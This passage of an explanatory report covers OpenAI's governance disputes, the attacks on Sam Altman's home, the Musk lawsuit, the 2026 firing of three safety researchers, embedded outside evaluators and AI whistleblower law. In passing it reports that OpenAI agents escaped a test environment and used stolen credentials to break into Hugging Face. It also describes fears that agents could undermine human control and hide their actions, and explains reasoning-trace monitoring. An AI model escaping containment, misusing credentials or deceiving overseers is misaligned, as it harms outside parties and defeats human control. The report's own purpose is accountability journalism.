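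Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time, objected when OpenAI created its capped-profit company, because he thought the plan badly undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissenting vote "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI answered that several employees remembered him abstaining, and gave The New Yorker the minutes. The employees' memories are relevant, but the minutes prove little, because their accuracy is disputed. If the notes are right, OpenAI left a director's objection out of the record that a regulator would have consulted.

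OpenAI had promised Jan Leike's superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, but four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between one and two percent. Leike complained to Mira Murati, whose evidence did much to get Altman fired. She told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

After she left in 2024 to start her own AI company, Josh Kushner, an investor and close ally of Altman, called her. He praised her leadership, then said he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". Farrow and Marantz wrote that this seemed to be a veiled threat. Kushner's representative replied that the account did not "convey full context", and Altman said he had not known about the call.

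In his answer, Kushner did not deny saying the words. They could have been a friend's clumsy warning, and whether they were a threat depends on his tone, which the listener can judge best. Still, the founder of a new company needs a good reputation to attract investors and recruits, and a well-connected investor who brings it up is able to damage it. Mowshowitz joked that a good leader always wants to be unaware of such a call. The joke suggests that Altman arranged it, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

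### Objections to the article

Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post on 10 April, a few hours after the firebombing. In the same post he wrote that he was "not proud of handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board" and apologized to people he had hurt, TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported. He later said that "incendiary" was a bad choice of word on a tough day, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. He told The New Yorker that he did not remember several of the episodes or remembered them differently. That is possible for events several years old, but not remembering an event does not rebut someone else's notes about it.

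Independent readers had better objections. In the blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), a subscriber to the magazine complained that the article contained "very little new" and that it raised interesting reports, such as one about Altman's possible successor, but dismissed them as rumor. The first complaint is partly fair, since much about the firing was already public, but the Karnofsky vote and the Kushner call were not well known. Mowshowitz found the article mostly fair, though he thought it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and sometimes framed details as a "gotcha".

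One OpenAI employee, known by the pseudonym Roon, responded to the substance of the article. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity, a company representative told them it was "not, like, a thing". Roon replied that his team, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, was one of OpenAI's largest research programs. He named some of its work, including the search for deceptive behavior in models. His reply corrected a misleading impression that the company's own representative had helped create.

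### The attacks on Altman's home

At about 3:45 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He was carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the document also appeared to list the heads of other AI companies.

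State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors added firearm and explosives charges. He pleaded not guilty. An FBI official described the attack as "planned, targeted and extremely serious". According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. Both descriptions may be accurate, because people with psychosis can make plans.

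Much less is known about the second incident. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) reported that two people allegedly fired shots from a vehicle at Altman's home early on Sunday 12 April, and that police later arrested them and seized three guns. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported that it was unclear whether they had meant to target him, and that OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated to the firebombing. The shooting is therefore poor evidence of anti-AI violence. A shooting in Indianapolis a few days earlier is stronger evidence, because someone fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councilor who had supported a data center and left a note that read "no data centers". Even so, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend.

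### Whether words caused the violence

Critics of AI condemned the firebombing. Fortune (2026) reported that Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups that want to halt AI development, said the suspect had never been a member of either. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate.

A person can condemn an attack without evidence about its cause, but blaming it on someone else's words requires evidence that the attacker had encountered those words and that they influenced what he did.

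Altman came close to making that claim about The New Yorker. He wrote that someone had warned him that the article "made things more dangerous for me", and that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". NonZero Newsletter read this as suggesting a causal link. The only public evidence for one is that the article appeared a few days before the attack. Moreno-Gama had joined Pause AI's online forum about two years earlier, so his interest in the subject predated the article. The reported excerpts of his document dealt with extinction, while the article was mainly about Altman's honesty. The article might still have drawn his attention to Altman, but nobody has shown that he read it.

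The case for blaming people who warn of extinction is stronger, because the document repeated their central fear. Pause AI said Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on its forum, and that none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". The group has an obvious interest in playing down any link to the attack. If prosecutors are right about the document, warnings about AI probably did shape how he justified the attack.

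The warnings of extinction were not necessarily irresponsible, and if they amount to incitement, so do Altman's own. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Platformer cited this record to argue that AI's own builders had done much to create the public's fear. The writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but anyone can check the quotations.

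Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", as Fortune (2026) reported. He may have been right about some of it, and John Sherman's remark about burning down data centers was a fair target. But nobody can answer an accusation against "some of the conversation", because it doesn't identify the speaker or the words.

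The essayist Jordan Shatal made a more careful argument, which The AI Daily Brief summarized: if AI threatens everyone's life, on what moral principle should believers stop at writing articles? One answer is that violence could be justified by its consequences only if it worked, and an attack on one executive would leave every other AI company operating and turn the public against the cause. Many people also think murder is wrong whatever is at stake. Shatal's question applies equally to people who warn about nuclear war, and it has no bearing on whether their warnings are true.

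Altman's appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric" was reasonable, since his house had just been firebombed, but not all his colleagues were following it. Around that time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, publicly asked its leaders to "stop caricaturing Anthropic".

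### The former directors in court

The trial began in late April and lasted three weeks. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He also wanted the court to remove Altman as chief executive, so any evidence that Altman was dishonest helped his case.

Much of that evidence came from people who had helped fire Altman in 2023. Four of them, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them, and Musk's lawyers used their accounts to challenge his truthfulness.

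OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy had tested the accusations before the trial. Her questions about the unchecked stories in Sutskever's memo fairly challenged his evidence. Her questions about Toner's ties to AI safety funders and the proposed merger with Anthropic concerned Toner's judgment and loyalties. They could make a listener more cautious about Toner's opinions, but they did not weaken Murati's account of her own dealings with Altman.

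Critics face closer scrutiny in court than on a podcast. When Toner spoke on a podcast in 2024, she chose her examples and OpenAI's chairman replied with a prepared statement, so neither had to answer the other's questions. A witness in a lawsuit can be prosecuted for lying and faces questions from a lawyer whose job is to find the weak points. Each side can also demand the other's documents. The public can read what named people said, whereas WilmerHale had delivered its findings on Altman in private briefings.

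Eddy's questions helped both sides. They revealed how much Sutskever had taken from Murati, which weakened his memo but made Murati's own testimony more important. Murati then supported the general complaint from direct experience, which Sutskever lacked for the stories she had told him.

The four witnesses' accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever relied on Murati, and the directors relied partly on both of them, so an error by Murati could have spread to the other three. But Toner and McCauley also had their own dealings with Altman, including his alleged misstatement of McCauley's opinion of Toner. The four testified under oath, but so did Altman, and witnesses under oath can still misremember. Settling the dispute would have required deciding whom to believe, which the jury ultimately did not need to do.

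### What the jury and the judge decided

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

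Musk had claimed that the defendants breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors found both claims barred by the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. They therefore never considered whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether, as OpenAI argued in its defense, Musk had behaved improperly himself by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business. Reports that OpenAI was found "not liable" are correct, but readers can easily mistake this for a finding that it did nothing wrong.

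The verdict neither confirms nor contradicts the former directors' testimony. Fortune (2026) gave the deadline for suing as three years, and Musk sued in 2024, so the jurors must have thought that he could have sued in 2021 or earlier. The board didn't dismiss Altman until November 2023, so a juror could have believed everything Toner said about the dismissal and still voted against Musk.

### Witnesses in a rival's lawsuit

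Musk's case gave the former directors' complaints their most rigorous public test, but it also associated those complaints with a man who had other reasons to attack Altman. While Farrow was reporting, he received nearly a dozen calls from government officials, investors and rivals, and many people repeated lurid claims about Altman's private life as common knowledge. He investigated for months and found no evidence for the most persistent and serious claims. He also obtained dossiers from Musk's intermediaries, some of whom Musk had paid. In the radio interview, Farrow said these thin or false claims obscured the real criticism of Altman.

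They could do so by making every accusation look like part of the same campaign. OpenAI had already encouraged that suspicion when it subpoenaed nonprofits to look for funding from Musk. Someone who knew about the dossiers, and then heard Musk's lawyers quote Toner and Murati, might reasonably wonder whether the witnesses were helping him. But Sutskever wrote his memo, and the directors acted on it, months before Musk sued, and the Amodeis had fallen out with Altman years earlier. The lawsuit cannot have prompted any of those complaints, although Musk later used them in it.

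One can believe the witnesses without believing Musk. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman lies a lot, compared the two men's accounts of their falling-out over OpenAI and concluded that Altman's was more accurate.

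## September to December 2026: the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to demand documents or question witnesses under oath in the company's next big dispute with safety staff, as both sides could in Musk's lawsuit. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. OpenAI employees helped them, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired two of the employees who had worked on the investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang.

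### The accusations and the answers

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Early reports suggested that some of the material had gone to an outside safety organization. OpenAI did not publish the details, so almost everything known about the individual accusations comes from the people accused. They gave their accounts on X and in a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter was made public on 8 October.

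Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them, or put the reason in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

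In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni added that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies at the time. They wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies "as they then stood". This careful wording leaves open the possibility that he broke a rule without meaning to, or followed a rule that OpenAI later changed. An investigator's contact can overstep, for instance by passing on the design of an unreleased model unrelated to the incident, but a contact who repeats only what managers have approved is of little use to an independent investigator.

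Balesni's case concerned a wider group of outsiders, as he was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of deception or other misbehavior. This method fails if new designs let models reason in a form that people cannot read. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree on limits, and he could hardly negotiate these without talking to outsiders about what the companies were building.

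According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. He and his co-authors wrote that he had kept his managers informed, had discussed the work with executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, described a similar precaution. Removing sensitive details shows good faith, but an employee may misjudge which details are sensitive. The executives and board members could confirm at least part of Balesni's account.

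OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She answered that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

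If Wang's account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh penalty for a mistake she reported herself. But OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once. Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check, because her requests to IT and her message to the executive should have timestamps.

### What OpenAI denied, and what it left open

OpenAI replied to the published letter on 9 October. It wrote in a post on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave NPR a memo in which an unnamed research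 leader had told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three of them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In the letter they all signed, the three did not directly accuse the company of firing them for their views, but they asked it not to use the firings as a pretext for ending its work with outside evaluators.

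Some evidence contradicts that accusation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing, including 394 from OpenAI, so her opinion alone is a poor explanation for her dismissal. Altman had also backed a call for the industry to slow down by the time the firings became public.

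Still, OpenAI's denial and the researchers' complaint can both describe the same conduct. If Korbak lost his job over how he talked to METR, OpenAI can call that mishandling information and he can call it safety work. NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the violations "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the case against at least one of them. If so, the dispute is about whether the contact broke a rule and whether the rule was clear at the time.

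OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess". This lends some support to the researchers' complaint that staff did not know what the rules allowed, although a company can clarify rules that were already clear enough to enforce.

### Rumors inside the company

The three researchers also answered accusations that OpenAI had not made publicly. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra models and the security concerns it raised. Korbak and his co-authors denied being the source. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That makes them less likely to have been the source, though people sometimes leak things that hurt their own cause.

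Another rumor was that one or more of the three had shared a memo written for the board. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them and had given them "no chance to respond to what we believe is a mistaken assumption". Wang wrote that colleagues were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us", but did not say who was spreading them. Three sudden dismissals would lead to rumors in any office, but OpenAI made them more likely by announcing, a month after a well-publicized leak, that the three had mishandled information, without saying which information.

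If managers did spread the story about the memo, they treated the researchers unfairly even if the story was true. After they had left, the researchers might never learn what their former colleagues had heard, and so might have no chance to respond.

### Why outsiders cannot easily judge an accusation of leaking

OpenAI holds the emails, access logs and policies that would show what happened, but it has some good reasons not to publish them. If the three did share secrets, describing those secrets would spread them further. Employers also keep disciplinary matters private to protect the people involved, and a wrong detail could lead to a defamation suit. The researchers presumably still owe OpenAI confidentiality, so they could not publish a document to show that it was harmless without risking the offense OpenAI accused them of.

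A dismissal for a real breach can also look the same from outside as one made on a pretext, because in both cases the company investigates, cuts off access without warning and gives the public a short, vague explanation. People who work with outside evaluators are especially vulnerable to a pretext. They handle sensitive information every day, so a determined manager could probably find some lapse, but they also have more opportunities to cause a serious breach.

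Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". The prediction proves little, since lawyers often advise employers to stay silent even when they have a strong case. But the invitation weakens OpenAI's best excuse for vagueness, because privately telling a former employee what she did would not reveal a secret to anyone who didn't already know it.

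Several kinds of evidence would help to tell a breach from a pretext:

- The written policies, with their dates. A rule that OpenAI wrote after a conversation cannot justify firing someone for it.
- The messages to METR and other outsiders, compared with what OpenAI had agreed to let them see. METR has copies of what it received, but it declined to comment on the firings.
- The record of approvals. Balesni's managers either knew what he was sharing or did not.
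- The treatment of other employees who shared similar material or opened a misdirected email. If they kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.
- The start of the investigation and the event that prompted it. A search that began with a security alert is more credible than one that began after a researcher annoyed an executive.
- Earlier warnings. OpenAI speaks of repeated violations, and most employers would have mentioned the first one before firing someone for the second.

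The committee the researchers wrote to could commission an independent reviewer to examine all of this privately and publish only a conclusion on each accusation. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or board committee is known to have made a finding about the dismissals, and neither side has released the records.

The vague explanation let others supply their own. On the day the news broke, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for caution with his "firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The word "whistleblowers" was premature, because the three denied leaking to the press and nobody had shown that they had reported wrongdoing to a regulator. The campaigner's complaint about the firings is fair only if OpenAI had no good reason for them.

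The researchers' claim that the firings frightened their colleagues is easier to believe, though it too is secondhand. An employee who talks to outside evaluators and cannot tell which conversation would get them fired has reason to be frightened, whether or not they think the three were innocent.

### Two researchers who resigned

Two other researchers resigned from leading AI companies that autumn. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in The Atlantic within days of the firings. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his argument. Robinson thought OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error, a method that becomes too dangerous as AI grows more capable, and he cited the company's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart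 and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wrote that it should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Robinson without attacking him. The spokesperson said the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This addressed the substance of his criticism, but only partly, because a list of improvements does not show that they are keeping up with the pace he complained about. The same week, OpenAI canceled the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. The cancellation supports the company's claim that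 it can stop, but also Robinson's worry about how close to release a risky model can get.

Robinson criticized OpenAI in public more harshly than the three researchers had before it fired them, but OpenAI responded to him much more politely. This gives only weak support to OpenAI's claim that it does not punish criticism, because he had already left and could no longer be fired. The difference also has an innocent cause. A company need not explain why someone resigned, but reporters will ask why it fired someone, and it can hardly answer without accusing that person of something.

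Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and said this was "not a marketing stunt". His message received more than 100 million views on X within a day and drew lawmakers' attention.

Some people responded that the message was part of an organized campaign. Obsolete rejected this, arguing that no astroturf campaign could attract so many views so quickly and joking that if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image". This argument is incomplete. Organizers can prepare a message that then spreads because people find it interesting, so a high view count doesn't rule out a campaign. A better reason for doubt is that the warning followed weeks of news about AI agents breaking into other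 companies' systems, which was enough to alarm the public without an organizer. Those who allege a campaign need evidence of payments, shared drafts or coordinated accounts. Such evidence exposed the accounts linked to Build American AI, but Obsolete mentions none in Coxon's case.

Even if a campaign group did promote the message, Coxon could still have been sincere, and he could still have been right about what his colleagues believed.

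Obsolete blamed "the usual suspects" for the conspiracy theories and did not attribute them to Anthropic. Anthropic's public actions that month were more conciliatory than hostile. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the company pledged to let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. These steps may not have been a response to Coxon, and they don't show how Anthropic treated him in private. But a company that is itself warning about AI has less reason to discredit a former employee for doing the same.

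### A critic on OpenAI's board

OpenAI gave one critic a say in who directs the company. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. While working at OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI systems could threaten the people who build them.

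The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA reported his statement that rapid progress could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining OpenAI because it could reduce the risk substantially if it rose to the challenge. He also thought that OpenAI's recent incidents supported an old fear that agents trained to earn as much reward as possible might learn to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

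Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. His appointment is the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply shuts critics out. It is also hard to reverse, because the company would be badly embarrassed if a safety expert resigned from that committee in protest. But other members can outvote him, and one appointment does not show how managers treat lesser-known employees who have no vote.

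The three researchers addressed their letter to the committee he had joined three weeks before the firings became public. He and the other members are therefore well placed to find out whether OpenAI had good grounds for the firings.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic and give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The fired researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to abandon this promise, end its work with METR or narrow what evaluators could see.

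OpenAI continued to work with METR, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. One of the three was Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found, so ties to him evidently did not disqualify a group. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot, and the terms are narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
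|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
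| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These are serious investigations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's team may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

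Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Few employees work under such restrictions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

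Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than independent evaluation. He noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's pledge. He concluded the company seemed to be retreating from that stronger promise, though he hoped the pilot would lead to its fulfillment.

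By early December OpenAI had therefore kept only part of its promise. It had let outside evaluators in but restricted their access, and at least two of the four arrangements were due to end within months. A longer program may follow, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the six-week pilot an "initial exercise". The narrow terms do not show why OpenAI fired the three researchers, since a company might have chosen the same terms because it worried about real leaks or because it disliked scrutiny.

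The terms affect anyone who now holds a job like Korbak's. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The fired researchers had asked for clear rules on working with outsiders, and these terms are clearer. They also mean that an employee who is not on the list cannot tell Apollo about a problem without OpenAI finding out.

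## What the law protects: employees, directors and outside groups

An OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's approved list can still report a safety problem to the government, and since January 2026 California has given some of those who do new protection. Protection depends on the critic's relationship to the company, what they reveal and whom they tell. A safety researcher who writes to the state's attorney general is much better protected than a former director who gives a newspaper the same facts.

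### Employees in California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It does not protect an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter objected to this gap. SB 53, the AI safety law about which OpenAI demanded documents from Encode, partly fills it.

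Under SB 53, any employee of a company that trains the most powerful models can report a breach of the act, such as publishing a false statement about the company's safety plan or failing to tell the state about a serious incident within 15 days. Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these are the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The phrase could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who study catastrophes. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to guess whether they are covered.

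The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large, and that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

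The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these limits leave out. To be protected, an employee who foresaw it would have needed reason to expect a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties. Afterwards, OpenAI might not have had to report it to the state as a loss of control, because the definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* requires death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The July draft of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, simply counted any loss of control of an advanced model as a critical safety incident.

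SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients. The text on Counsel Stack lists the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR were not protected disclosures under SB 53, even if everything he told METR was accurate and OpenAI fired him for it. The same list applies to contracts. A company may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not stop it from paying the employee to promise never to criticize it in public.

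These provisions don't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, since every employee can now report a company for breaking its published safety commitments, which was not possible before those commitments had legal force.

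### What an employee can win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a judge to stop it. According to the California Legislature, a successful plaintiff can also recover attorney's fees. Most usefully, once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the firing, the company, which has the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

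That rule helps only if the report was protected. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a consumer product would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. To use California's general law, she would have to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal.

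Private lawsuits are the main deterrent to retaliation, because the state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2023. LawAI found that an employee may use the channel in "good faith", but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Someone who reports a sincere but weakly supported concern may therefore have no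 retaliation claim if their name gets out.

### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding reports to the commission's staff about possible securities law violations, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts contained a similar waiver.

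The rule covers only information about a possible securities violation. That could include an executive telling investors that a model passed a test it failed, but it may not include an executive skipping the test and telling investors nothing about it. The rule mainly lets the SEC punish the company. An employee who wants compensation must use a different law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay for retaliation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this remedy is only for people who had reported to the SEC itself.

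### Bills before Congress

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people for reporting more things. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or any failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

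The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, which warned that foreign governments could steal OpenAI's models, closely fits that description. The bill lets employees tell regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and others working for the employer who have authority to act. Aschenbrenner would still have had to argue that the directors who received his memo were among these people.

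An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if there was no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add quick court orders against retaliation and a ban on discouraging reports, modeled on the SEC's rule. It also wants Congress to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories requested.

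None of this was law in early December 2026. The bill was introduced and sent to a Senate committee in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records no later action. In June 2026 its main sponsors, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion draft from the same period, the Great American AI Act, also bars retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would restrict state law for three years, so employees could lose some state protections while gaining a federal one.

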